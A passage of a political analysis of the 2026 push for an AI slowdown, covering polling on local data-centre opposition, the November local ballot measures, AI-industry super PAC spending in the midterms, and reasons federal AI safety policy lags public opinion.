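China's government has been openly hostile to calls for a slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who called the American debate "fear-mongering". But one analyst told Forlini that President Xi Jinping wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of advanced models. Many people in China suspect that a slowdown is meant to preserve America's lead.

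### Data centres are the easier target

In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% were in favour, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. By June and July, opposition had reached 61%. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by about 12 points, so the increase came from people changing their minds. It rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats.

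General pessimism about AI did not rise along with opposition to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to mean much. Opposition to data centres is therefore a poor measure of opposition to AI, let alone to general AI. People complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which would bother them just as much if the data centres ran only narrow AI tools.

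On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and some towns there banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

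Local measures tend to appear where people are already angry, so these results exaggerate opposition in the country as a whole. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many opponents would accept a data centre with conditions. In that poll, 57% preferred a local ban to a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to one with safeguards.

Some campaigners hope to slow AI by limiting the computing available for it. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development. Local bans are unlikely to slow general AI unless enough communities adopt them at once, because companies can build in places that want the tax revenue.

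### Did AI decide the midterms?

In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Even if that entire 1% had switched from one party to the other, the margin would have changed by only two points. The same poll found that people wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as on health insurers and drug companies.

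The 1% may understate the effect, because voters concerned about data centres could have named another issue. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and many of the advertisements linked data centres to electricity prices and corruption. Someone angry about a power bill would probably tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district.

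Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring rapid AI development, but this means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with shaping key races, though Republicans were losing seats for other reasons too.

Groups funded by the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument about regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. (Super PACs are political groups that may spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.) The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million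 each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, though neither network wants to stop general AI.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, about 42% of their total primary spending. Public First outspent Leading the Future, but Bores still lost. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a clear opponent of regulation.

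By late October, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In the most expensive of these, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4 million to $5 million, by varying estimates, to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

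Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the result is only partly about AI. The groups can still advertise high success rates by supporting candidates who were certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) reports that the main cryptocurrency network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

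Public hostility seems to have changed the industry's political tactics. Sledge's sources think the super PACs avoided contested races because they had realised how unpopular AI was, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. When the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September, they were responding more directly to warnings from their own researchers, including a former Anthropic employee's widely shared resignation message, than to public hostility. AI company employees had already made a similar request in the July letter, which had more than 1,200 signatures according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

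### Why policy lags behind opinion

Much of the apparent gap between public support for a ban and government policy disappears when voters are offered other options, because most prefer mandatory standards. But Congress has not passed those standards either, even though respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred them to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The usual explanations are that voters care too little about the issue, that they trust neither party, that industry money blocks new laws, and that leaders fear losing to China.

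If voters care too little about a subject, politicians can ignore their views on it in an ordinary election, but not in a ballot on that subject alone. The contrast between Cygnal's 1% and the 40 local victories fits this well. But data centres are local and visible, unlike general AI, so a statewide vote on pausing advanced AI would be a much better test.

Distrust of both parties matters because voters can't reward either one if the two look the same. On Newsweek's scorecard, Republican and Democratic lawmakers had similar average positions on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, the AI issue that campaigns fought over. In Annenberg's early survey, 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest such share among eight policy areas. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought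 either party had an advantage on AI, even after Trump rejected a slowdown.

Industry money was not very effective in contested elections in 2026, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But it can influence lawmakers without changing who wins. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, which may have bought goodwill from people who will write the next laws. The threat of a well-funded opponent may also keep some bills from being introduced, which election results would not show.

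Rivalry with China explains the resistance to a slowdown better than it explains the lack of basic rules. Trump cites it as the reason for pressing ahead, and Casar says some people in the industry oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Most voters are less persuaded, judging by the Fox News poll that Balara described. Fear of China is a weak reason to reject incident reports or outside audits, since these need not slow anyone much.

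The evidence therefore favours different explanations for different policies. Low salience and the similarity of the parties probably explain most of the delay over federal safety standards, while Trump's view of the race with China is the main obstacle to a slowdown. If the new Congress passes safety standards now that the industry's candidates have lost, fear of the industry's money may have mattered more than the elections alone suggest. A verifiable agreement with China would test whether the race is the main obstacle to a slowdown, because a president who still refused to slow down could no longer give it as the reason.
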